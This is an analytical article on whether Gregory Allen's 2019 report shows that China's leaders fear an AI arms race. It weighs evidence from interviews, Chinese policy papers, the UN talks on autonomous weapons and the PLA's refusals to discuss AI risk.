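# Gregory Allen's claim that Chinese leaders fear an AI arms race

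## What Allen reported in 2019

In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (February 2019), the American analyst Gregory C. Allen reported that Chinese officials had begun to voice worry about an arms race in artificial intelligence (AI) and about clashes that AI weapons might set off by accident. Allen wrote the paper as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank on national security. Journalists soon shortened his finding to "China is worried". That easily becomes the claim that China's leaders fear an AI arms race, which is broader than what Allen wrote. The claim matters because two rivals who fear the same thing may have something to talk about.

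In an AI arms race, rival states speed up their military AI because each fears that the other will get ahead. Unintended escalation is a separate danger, in which an accident or misreading makes a clash grow although neither side chose it. Governments can respond with arms control, meaning agreed limits on having, building or using weapons, usually with some way to check compliance. Or they can hold a risk-reduction dialogue, which does not limit weapons and aims only to make accidents and misreadings less likely. Diplomats call unofficial meetings between scholars and former officials track-two dialogue, or "track 1.5" when serving officials join them.

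### Four trips to China

Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018. In July, Tsinghua University and the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs invited him to the World Peace Forum in Beijing. In October he attended the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, as a guest of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science and a strategic studies institute. In November JP Morgan hosted him at a technology conference in Hong Kong, and in December he joined a fact-finding trip to Shenzhen arranged by the Atlantic Council and the Swedish foreign ministry. On these trips he spoke with dozens of people: senior officials of the Chinese foreign ministry, heads of military AI research organisations, experts at government think tanks, and company executives. Some spoke on condition of anonymity, and he did not name them.

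This access was unusual, but much of it came by invitation. Claudio Bertolotti, who attended the Xiangshan Forum with the Italian delegation, notes that China's defence ministry organises the event and chooses its foreign guests. His *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare* gives an independent account of one of the speeches that Allen relies on. Bertolotti's *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence* lists Allen among the forum's speakers, on the uses of AI in gathering and analysing intelligence. At least some Chinese experts already knew Allen's work, since a Chinese government think tank had summarised a 2017 report on AI and national security that he wrote with Taniel Chan. People who talk to such a visitor can expect their words to reach Washington, which may be a reason either to speak frankly or to choose their words carefully.

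Allen warned that China's leadership is a large group with diverse views, and that any attempt to generalise about it is "essentially guaranteed to oversimplify".

### The evidence of concern

Allen set out sixteen numbered judgments in the CNAS report. Most deal with industry: talent, technical standards, investment and above all computer chips. In the third, which made the news, he wrote that Chinese officials and government reports had recently "begun to express concern in multiple diplomatic forums" about arms race dynamics in AI, and about the need for international cooperation on new norms and "potentially arms control". He supported this with six pieces of evidence, three public and three private.

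The first is a keynote speech that Fu Ying, vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of China's legislature, gave on 15 July 2018 at what Allen calls China's largest international relations conference. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the threat of AI to mankind, that countries should cooperate to prevent it, and that China wanted a leading part in writing the norms. Lora Saalman, an American researcher who spoke on three AI panels at the Tsinghua meetings that month, said in the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* that the debates were not purely academic, given that people of Fu's rank chaired them. Still, Fu had been a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and Allen adds in a footnote that she plays an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think-tank audiences. In the lines Allen quotes,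 she speaks of a threat to mankind in general and does not mention an arms race.

Officials were more specific in private. One told Allen that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because states may attack each other more readily with machines when they risk no casualties of their own. Others feared that wider use of AI systems would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely, since no well-defined norms govern how such systems behave or how others should interpret them. Allen names none of these officials, so readers cannot check their remarks. But the first official was not alone in worrying about the threshold. At a later Xiangshan Forum, Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), said publicly that replacing soldiers with robots might prevent casualties but "also makes war easier", as Huang reported in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing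 asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*.

The remaining private source came from the military side, which matters especially because the PLA answers to the Communist Party and not to the ministries whose diplomats do most of the talking abroad. At a closed roundtable during the World Peace Forum, a senior scholar from a PLA think tank supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He said they would be hard to build because AI is cheap, it spreads easily, and outsiders cannot easily monitor it. Arms control usually depends on each side being able to see what the other has, and inspectors would find copies of a computer program much harder to count than missile silos.

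Allen also cites a white paper on AI security that an influential government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), released in September 2018. He reports that it calls on the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races among countries. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, includes the phrase, but only as a single clause in a passage on research ethics, which also lists bringing algorithms into line with human values and sharing the wealth that AI creates. CAICT does not explain what it means by an arms race or how a state would avoid one. It opens the same chapter of recommendations by urging China to take the strategic initiative in international competition over AI.

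A few pages later, the white paper calls on the governments of the world's major countries to set up a mechanism for exchange and dialogue on AI development, agree on ethical standards and prevent malicious uses. Allen does not quote this passage, though it would have supported his claim better than what he quoted. The call is general and does not mention armies, but it is a published call from a state institute for governments to talk. China's national AI plan of July 2017 carries far more authority than a think tank's white paper, but on this subject it promises only to deepen international cooperation on AI laws and rules. Allen says plainly that the plan does not address arms races.

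Allen finally cites Jack Ma, then chairman of the internet company Alibaba, who spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. According to Allen, Ma said explicitly that global competition over AI could lead to war. Ma's remarks in Allen's footnote are less specific. He said that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War, the second had caused the Second, and a third was now coming. The South China Morning Post's *Technological revolution could plunge us into another world war* likewise reports that Ma warned about new technology in general and the social problems it creates, while also trusting technology to do good. Ma was a businessman, so his remarks add little to a case about what officials think.

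Of the Chinese statements Allen quotes in support of this judgment, only the one from the white paper contains the words "arms race". The others are about AI as a common threat, how easy it is to start a fight, or how hard it is to interpret a machine's behaviour. Allen's summary reasonably groups them together, but the private statements are stronger evidence of worry about unintended escalation than of worry about a race.

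### Military AI as inevitable

Allen's fourth judgment begins with the word "despite" and should be read with the third. He wrote that most of China's leadership sees greater military use of AI as inevitable and "is aggressively pursuing it". For this judgment, his main evidence is public and comes from named sources.

On 24 October 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, addressed the Xiangshan Forum. He described the goal of narrowing the gap with the world's advanced military powers by exploiting a revolution in information and "intelligent" technology. Chinese officers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for a coming stage of war built on AI, which will follow the present stage built on information technology. The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive of the state arms maker NORINCO, said, "In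 future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He also thought AI might come to dominate military command, as humans do today. Bertolotti also heard the speech, and his summary agrees with Allen's on the main points, that AI would increasingly shape command systems and that automatic systems would take a growing part in combat.

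Allen also reported that the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan had sold the United Arab Emirates its Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone that customers could order with missiles or machine guns. Ziyan advertised that the drone could carry out targeted precision strikes autonomously.

The same person could be concerned about military AI and still want China to pursue it. The forum had put AI and the changing form of war on its agenda for the first time that year. Yang (2018) interviewed Yang Yi, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. She called military AI an unstoppable trend and said that international rules for it were missing, but she advised China to build up its "asymmetric" capabilities and to follow closely both other powers' military programmes and the making of international rules, so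 as to strengthen its own strategic position.

Allen does not think that such behaviour proves the concern false. He observes that states have often lamented an arms race while competing hard in it. A government that fears falling behind has reason both to regret the race and to speed up. He sees one stronger sign of possible insincerity in the narrow definition of autonomous weapons that China presented to the United Nations in April 2018.

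### The drone scenario

The technology site The Verge published an interview with Allen, *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019), on the day the study came out. In it, Allen gave his most concrete example, which an anonymous Chinese official had described to him. The example is not in the report, although the report contains both of its elements, the lower threshold and the misreading.

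Suppose that one state sends a drone into airspace that another state contests. Its commanders might hold back if the aircraft had a pilot, but they consider this flight minor because nobody on their side can die. The other state's commanders consider it equally minor to shoot the drone down, since they will kill nobody. Neither side knows how the other will interpret its act. The state that lost the drone may see an attack on its armed forces, while the state that fired may have seen the flight as a deliberate challenge. As Allen told The Verge, there is "no agreed framework on what message is being sent".

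More autonomy adds further uncertainty. If a robot fires a warning shot at soldiers, they have no obvious way to tell whether a human commander decided to warn them or the machine responded by itself. They can learn something about the enemy's intentions from a commander's warning, but perhaps nothing from an automatic response. Allen called unintended escalation of this kind "a real and legitimate threat". This is his own assessment as an American analyst, not further testimony from China.

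Two states could end up in this scenario without an arms race, even if each had only a handful of drones. A race would make it more likely by pushing machines into service before anyone has settled how to interpret them, a connection Vincent drew when he wrote of a "rush" to put AI into weapons. A shared understanding of what a downed drone means would help in the official's scenario even if neither side gave up any aircraft, but it would do little to slow a race.

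### Officials, leaders and recommendations

Vincent attributed the worry to "experts and politicians in China" in his opening and to China itself in his headline. Allen's wording is more careful at first. He attributes the ambition to be at the forefront of AI to "China's leadership – including President Xi Jinping", and he can cite a study session on AI that Xi led in October 2018 for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group. He attributes concern about arms races to "Chinese officials and government reports", and quotes nothing on that subject from Xi or any other member of the Politburo. But in the fourth judgment he writes that "despite expressing concern on AI arms races, most of China's leadership" pursues military AI, which attributes the concern to the leadership as well, without new evidence. Readers who concluded that China's leaders fear an arms race therefore had some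 support in Allen's text, though only in a subordinate clause.

Other accounts of the same research emphasize different points. In *Analysing China's race with the US for AI dominance*, Soo (2019) interviewed Allen that February for a podcast about the contest for technological supremacy. In April, Allen briefed an American audience on his four trips. According to the summary in NSI's *Understanding China’s AI Strategy* (2019), Chinese leaders see wider use of AI as inevitable and regard AI as a "leapfrog" technology, in which a country that starts behind may suffer no handicap. The summary does not mention worry about an arms race. It is only one paragraph and may leave out a great deal, but its writer evidently did not consider that worry the main point.

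Allen does not base his recommendations on the claim that Chinese leaders fear an AI arms race. He asks American policymakers to translate and study Chinese documents as diligently as Chinese institutions study American ones, and in the conclusion of the CNAS report he urges them to develop expertise on Chinese AI. He also writes that the United States will need funding, focus and a willingness to make large changes if it wants to lead in AI, and that its leaders should prioritize their own country's competitiveness, which they can influence more than China's. He does not recommend talks with Beijing, whether on arms control or on reducing risk.

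In his interview with The Verge, Allen said, in Vincent's paraphrase, that some competition was to be expected but that the two countries also needed to cooperate, especially on these military questions. He linked this to a gap in expertise, saying that Chinese officials knew American thinking on autonomous warfare well, that American officials knew much less about Chinese thinking, and that such ignorance raises the chance of misunderstanding and conflict.

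## Whether the evidence shows real fear among China's leaders

Allen's meetings show that China's leaders are worried only if the people he met said they were worried, meant it, and spoke for those leaders. Any one of these conditions may be false even if the other two are true. An official may express a worry he does not share, or sincerely hold one that nobody above him has.

### What the interviews can support

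The easiest premise to accept is that people said these things. Anyone can check Fu Ying's speech and the CAICT white paper. We have only Allen's word for the private remarks, but he writes in the CNAS report that many other diplomats and PLA think-tank scholars echoed Fu. What they told him also resembles what Chinese military authors soon published in Chinese. But the sample is small. Of the dozens of people Allen met, he quotes only two in his report on military danger, one official and one PLA scholar, and he attributes a further worry to unspecified "Chinese officials". He does not say how many people he asked or how many had no such worry.

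It is much harder to show that the officials and scholars Allen interviewed spoke for the leadership. He met many of them around conferences that Chinese institutions staged partly for foreign guests, and explaining China to foreigners is part of their work. His footnote on Fu's role with American think tanks cites a Hoover Institution study of Chinese influence in the United States, so he himself identified his most senior named source as a practised advocate. She may have been sincere, but telling an American analyst that AI threatens everyone is part of a diplomat's job, whether or not she believes it and whether or not the Politburo has ever discussed it. Allen also warns that any generalisation about the leadership will oversimplify. His interviews show that some officials and scholars who deal with foreigners voiced concern, but not how far up that concern went.

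### A ban on weapons that nobody wants

Thirteen days after Allen's report came out, the columnist Cheryl Chumley argued in The Washington Times (2019) that China was only pretending to fear war so that others would hold back. She pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the billions it had committed, compared its talk of global controls with its record on climate change, and wrote that it "can't have it both ways". She granted that the danger might be real. Her suspicion about China's motive is reasonable, since a state would gain from limits that bound only its rivals. She missed the best evidence for it, which is in Allen's report.

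That evidence comes from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in April 2018, which 84 countries attended (Wareham 2018, *Report on Activities*). China submitted a position paper on 11 April, and two days later its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China expressed support for the ban only in the announcement, as the American analyst Elsa Kania (2018) points out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, although Allen describes the paper as supporting it. The paper also left out the support for a binding treaty that China had expressed in 2016. The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so every state could still develop and build such weapons. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous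 drone swarms.

China's paper defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. The Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter drone that Allen cited as an example of autonomous Chinese exports, is a fair case to check against that definition. Its maker, Ziyan, described its products to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019) and *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019). Because Ziyan sells the drones, it is more likely to exaggerate their autonomy than to understate it.

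| Characteristic in China's 2018 paper | The Blowfish A2, by its maker's account | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries guns or bombs, with a payload of 12 kg | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Ziyan's drones fly to the target by themselves but attack only after receiving an order; an operator can control them remotely | No |
| No way to terminate the device once it has started | Remote control implies that an operator can call it back, though Ziyan does not describe an abort function | Almost certainly not |
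| Indiscriminate effect: kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Ziyan advertises "precision bombardment" of a designated target | No |
| Evolution: learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Ziyan mentions no learning in use | No sign of it |

The table relies partly on what Ziyan said about its helicopter drones in general. The trade site Army Recognition reports something similar about a sister model, the Blowfish 1, which flies either by itself or under manual control from a ground station. At most, the drone fits one of the five characteristics, and China's ban would have allowed its sale, along with that of almost any other weapon an army might want to buy. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and no military seems interested in a machine that it cannot switch off, as Kania (2020) observes in *"AI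 Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*. The PLA's official 2011 dictionary has a more practical definition of an "AI weapon", as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That is much closer to what Ziyan was selling.

China repeated the five characteristics in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and proposed prohibiting systems that have all five. It called other systems acceptable, even highly autonomous ones, as long as humans can suspend them at any time, and it left each country to decide on its own safeguards.

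The 2018 definition, which Allen calls "bizarrely narrow", is good evidence that the ban was not a serious offer, but weaker evidence about whether anyone in Beijing was afraid. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected a ban outright, so China differed from them more in its rhetoric than in what it would give up. Kania gives a reason to think that one fear is genuine. The Communist Party prizes central control of its army and hesitates to give even human officers much freedom, let alone machines, so a weapon that acts on its own would worry the Party regardless of what its diplomats said in Geneva.

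### Racing and regretting it

Allen replies that states often complain about an arms race while taking part in it, and a small example from game theory makes this precise. Two states each choose to race or show restraint without knowing the other's choice. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers only illustrate two possible attitudes, and nobody has measured China's attitude.

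| Outcome | State A's ranking | State B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 |

State A prefers mutual restraint to a race, while State B prefers a race. Both always race, because racing gives each a higher payoff whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, while B gets 4 and 2. If the rival races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, while B gets 3 and 1. China's arming alone therefore doesn't show which kind of state it is, so Chumley can't infer from China's AI build-up that its leaders' fear is a pretence.

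If someone offered an agreement that bound both sides and that both could verify, A would accept it, moving from 2 to 3, and B would refuse. China's proposed ban was not that kind of agreement, and B could have proposed it without giving anything up. But A might have proposed it too if it doubted that a better one could be verified, and the PLA scholar who told Allen how hard AI is to monitor gave a reason for that doubt. The 2018 definition makes B somewhat more likely.

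China also has a plausible motive for B's ranking. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a survey of Chinese writing on military AI, describes a widespread hope that AI will let the PLA "overtake on the curve", as a slower car might pass a faster one in a bend. If both sides held back from military AI, the United States would keep its lead in older weapons, so a Chinese strategist who shares this hope has little reason to regret the race.

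But the example leaves out accidents. A state that welcomes the race can still fear a war that starts by mistake, before it is ready or over something it does not care about. Most of what the officials told Allen in private was about that danger, and A and B could both sincerely say the same things about it.

### What Chinese experts tell one another

Better evidence of sincerity comes from Chinese experts who write in Chinese for Chinese colleagues. This literature was still new in 2020. Kania, who was Allen's colleague at CNAS, found that military officers and strategists were beginning to debate the threats AI might pose to stability between the great powers, but that few experts were paying attention to the risks of autonomous weapons. The PLA had published no policy on how it tested them.

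Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. Most of the scholars he cites thought that AI and related technologies could damage strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms racing and making escalation harder to control. They distrusted systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, and several worried that operators would lose control of them. They still appeared to favour building AI weapons,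 which they saw as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

The combination of worry and ambition that Allen described in 2019 therefore also appears in Bresnick's 59 articles, whose writers were not addressing an American visitor. This makes it hard to dismiss the worry as a message meant for foreigners. However, Bresnick chose the articles because they dealt with difficulties, so they are more likely than average to express worry. He also does not claim that the writers have any influence in the PLA, and he notes that censorship and self-censorship may have shaped what they wrote.

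A companion article, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024), focuses on escalation. It draws on more than fifty Chinese papers, probably many of the same ones, and reports that almost every paper on the topic predicted that AI would make escalation harder to stop. For example, authors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and harder to control.

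These scholars disagree with their own army's theory of crises. According to official Chinese military writing, skilled commanders can control escalation and benefit from it, and guidance from 2013 describes measured escalation as a useful political tool. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon revise this position. If China's leaders shared the scholars' fear, they would have a reason to change the guidance, though they may be slow to do so. Still, the most authoritative texts available present escalation as easier to control than the journal articles do.

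The newer literature focuses on nuclear weapons. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions, misjudge situations because of poor data, and leave each side unable to work out why the other's machines acted as they did. The last fear is about the same kind of misreading that Allen's officials described, but with nuclear weapons involved. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies argued in a Chinese news outlet in April 2025 that building AI into nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation.

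All this is fear of accidental war, with some fear of an arms race. Yuan also writes that, from Beijing's perspective, American military AI will drive up an arms race, but his footnote contains only the placeholder "Chinese sources here". He has firmer support for China's worry that American AI could find its land- and sea-based nuclear forces and so remove its ability to strike back, which is a fear of losing the race. China's government expressed this fear officially in its July 2019 defence white paper, which Kania quotes as warning of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap.

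### What the government and its leaders say

The government's statements on the dangers of AI carry authority, but most are meant for foreign audiences, so they are less likely to be sincere than what scholars write for domestic readers. Those scholars, however, have little authority.

In December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted the country's first position paper on regulating military AI to a United Nations conference in Geneva. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* in the state newspaper China Daily, presents it as a call to safeguard global strategic stability. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, interprets it as an attempt to make Beijing look responsible. Both accounts can be right, and at the least the paper moved the subject from think tanks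 into official policy. The 2022 working paper endorses the position paper and adds that military AI should help to prevent the "escalation of unintended conflicts", which is almost exactly the worry that Allen reported. The same sentence lists fewer military casualties as a benefit, though one of the officials Allen cited had feared that weapons that spare soldiers' lives would make states more willing to attack. In a later submission, China (2025) takes the same general position, that military AI should help to maintain peace and comply with international law.

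Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, gives a franker account in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, published in June (Qi 2026). He writes that China has repeatedly said it does not seek an AI arms race, but that neither country is willing to look weak. He says each fears falling behind and so invests more, and the two may "win the race but lose security". This is State A's predicament. But Qi adds that neither side wants only to preserve the status quo, and that both hope to use AI to change it in their own favour, which is closer to State B. He worries mostly about accidental war, caused by faster decisions, opaque algorithms and a small incident that grows before commanders can stop it. He writes as a scholar, in English as well as Chinese, and does not claim to report what the leadership thinks.

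Among top leaders, Ding Xuexiang came closest to worrying about competition between states. Ding is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost circle. He made the remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, in answer to a question and not in his prepared address. The official summary is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). If countries descended into "disorderly competition" over AI, he said, it would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He compared AI to a car whose driver dares not accelerate without good brakes, and said that China would not engage in excessive international competition.

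This is much better evidence about the leadership than anything in Allen's report, because Ding is one of China's leaders. But Ding was talking about AI in general. The summary doesn't discuss weapons or armies, and it mentions nuclear safety and biosecurity only as fields in which the United Nations has useful experience. "Disorderly competition" might include a military race, or it might mean companies and governments cutting corners on safety.

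In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi Jinping asks how people are to get along with machines that think. He wants AI to remain "always under human control" and calls for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026). The full text does not mention war, weapons or an arms race. The fear here is that AI systems will escape the control of the people who run them. That could happen in a country with no rivals, whereas accidental war needs two states that misread each other. A hotline between two capitals might stop such a war, but it would not help people regain control of an AI system. The two fears overlap when an army loses control of an autonomous weapon during a crisis. Some of Bresnick's authors had this in mind, but Xi gave no such example.

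Fear of an AI arms race is easy to confuse with fear of uncontrolled AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction through AI, collected Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as signs of a wish to coordinate. The collection includes remarks by Xi and Ding alongside those of Chinese scientists who fear superhuman AI. Most of it concerns uncontrolled AI, so it adds little evidence for Allen's claim beyond Ding's answer. One item touches on both fears. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must keep the ability to press a stop button and that machines must not kill autonomously.

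Xi was also trying to win over an audience in Shanghai. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the speech among specialists, describes the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of AI development at a time of rising tension with the United States. When Xi has addressed the party about military AI, he has urged speed. Kania records that he told its 2017 congress to accelerate "military intelligentization", and Yuan quotes a similar instruction from the 2022 congress to develop unmanned, intelligent combat forces faster. Either State A or State B would give such orders, so they do not show that his concern about control is false. He came closer to addressing the danger of accidental war in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But that agreement covers only the most extreme case and would not help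 two commanders who misread a drone over contested airspace.

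## Whether China's military would talk

China's response to an offer of risk-reduction talks is better evidence that it fears an accident involving a rival's machines than its weapons programmes are. Both states in the payoff table arm, but a state that feared an accidental war would also have a reason to accept talks that limit no weapons. Still, a government can fear such an accident and refuse to discuss it with its rival.

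Talking can still mean revealing secrets or losing bargaining power. A government gains from talks if these losses are smaller than the reduction in the chance of an accidental war multiplied by the harm such a war would do. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reason for it. The government may think the danger is small, which would count against the fear Allen reported. But it may instead think the danger is serious and doubt that talks would reduce it by much, or think that it would lose too much by talking.

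### Two requests, two refusals

After his CNAS report, Allen became director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. By May 2022 he had moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he published *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. While he was at the Pentagon, he writes, the Defense Department twice asked China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to discuss AI risk. Both times the PLA "refused to allow the topic on the agenda". Neither the requests nor the refusals were classified, but the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

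Allen thought the talks were worth having because the United States would be exposed to failures in Chinese and Russian military AI even if it eliminated every accident in its own. A Chinese early-warning system might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and China might then retaliate. In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the Pentagon discuss AI and crisis stability with the PLA. Prominent Chinese figures had called for much the same. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in The New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI, and Fu Ying had published similar appeals.

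Allen attributes the refusals to China's incentives. The United States already publishes a good deal about how it tests and governs military AI, so China can learn this without giving anything in return. China also improves its reputation by calling for dialogue, while avoiding the drawbacks of taking part. Allen says the Oxford AI researcher Michael Wooldridge took these calls at face value when he cited China's diplomacy in a book as an encouraging sign. Allen adds that American officials know very little about how the PLA tests its AI or guards against accidents, and he considers that secrecy a danger in itself. He ends by saying that the world should at least know that "China is the one refusing to talk".

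Allen also says that statements by Chinese diplomats cannot replace talks with the PLA. The PLA answers to the Party, so the foreign ministry has no authority over it and cannot easily speak for it, although Xi leads both. Allen therefore wants the Pentagon and the PLA to meet directly.

This point weakens Allen's explanation. If the ministry cannot speak for the PLA, its diplomats may have sincerely wanted talks that officers blocked. China would have gained the same reputation without anyone planning it, and he gives no evidence that anyone did. Still, Xi could have told the PLA to accept the topic. The refusals suggest that nobody with power over the PLA was worried enough, or had enough faith in talks, to overrule it.

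The PLA's refusals mainly weaken the 2019 claim's inference that Chinese leaders who were worried would also be willing to talk. A PLA scholar supported something like arms control in 2018, but this was a poor guide to PLA policy, since the PLA later declined even to discuss the risks. The refusals do not show that Allen's sources were lying, and they do not cast doubt on the worries that Chinese specialists expressed to one another in Chinese journals. Allen is the only source for the refusals, and he had worked for the side that made the requests. He does not say when the PLA refused, who decided, or what reason it gave.

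### Other reasons to refuse

One possible reason is that openness is riskier for the weaker side. A weaker army may deter a stronger one partly by keeping it unsure of what it faces, and an honest discussion of how the weaker army's AI fails would show an enemy where to attack. Chinese authors make parts of this argument. Qi Haotian, whose essay also appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), warns that a weaker side that fears for its nuclear forces could face a choice between using them and losing them. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that such capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. On military matters, he advises both countries to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues".

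Sun has nonetheless warned elsewhere of an "intelligentized arms race" and suggested that the two countries give each other advance notice of deployments and simulate crises together. He is a scholar and does not speak for the PLA, but his position shows that someone can fear an arms race and still advise against substantive military talks for now. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, accepts part of this reasoning. He writes that the transparency needed for an agreement on military AI may expose real weaknesses and raise fears of espionage, which could deter either side.

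Beijing also ties military talks to wider disputes. In June 2023 it refused a formal meeting between its defence minister, Li Shangfu, and the US defense secretary at a conference in Singapore, according to Reuters' *China's snub of US military leader highlights escalation risk* (2023). Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the United States must first respect China's sovereignty, which in Chinese diplomacy mainly concerns Taiwan, and create the right "atmosphere and conditions" (The Washington Times, 2023). These disputes explain why China refuses meetings, but they are a weaker explanation for what Allen describes, because keeping a topic off an agenda suggests that the PLA was willing to meet about other things.

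Distrust of Washington's agenda fits the refusals better. In *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk describes conversations with retired Chinese military leaders in the six months before Allen's article. They saw the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its talk of "responsible AI" as a bad-faith attempt to get around multilateral negotiations on autonomous weapons. If serving officers agreed, they may have taken an invitation to discuss AI risk as a request to endorse American rules.

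Chinese academics still express this distrust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone (quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). She was talking more about AI safety in general than about the military. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), assigns some of the responsibility to Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao notes that China has asked for substantive technical talks but has not published its own agenda, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics.

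### What the PLA does discuss

In December 2024 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security, described a refusal that sounds like the one Allen reported. He said that when American officials tried to discuss China's military modernization, the answer was "no, we are not going to talk about that". He was answering a question about nuclear weapons, and he went on to name space and cyber as other fields without serious talks on reducing risk. AI does not appear in the official transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024). "Military modernization" could include it, but without an explicit reference Ratner's account is not a second source for Allen's. It does suggest that the PLA treats several sensitive subjects the same way, as one would expect if secrecy were the reason.

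Michael Chase, Ratner's deputy for China, said at the same event that Beijing sometimes values the political message of a cancelled meeting more than the meeting. The cancellations mainly affected senior leaders, while lower-ranking officers and officials were still meeting to discuss safety at sea and in the air, communication in a crisis, and the translation of military terms.

Two of these series met again last month. On 2 and 3 November the two militaries discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). The American account, reproduced in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), adds that they considered further channels for managing crises. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks*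 (2026) reports that later in the month officers in Shanghai reviewed how both sides were following their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. None of these accounts mentions AI, but they are short and may have left it out.

The PLA is thus willing to discuss accidents, including those in the waters and airspace where the drone scenario might take place. It seems to resist discussing AI in particular, so a general dislike of military talks is a poor explanation for its refusals.

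### Experts who do talk about it

Chinese and American experts have discussed military AI outside government for years. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS have held a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao said the dialogue grew out of a session on AI at the July 2019 World Peace Forum, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS. Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's American founders, said there that talk of an arms race in both capitals was a main reason for starting it.

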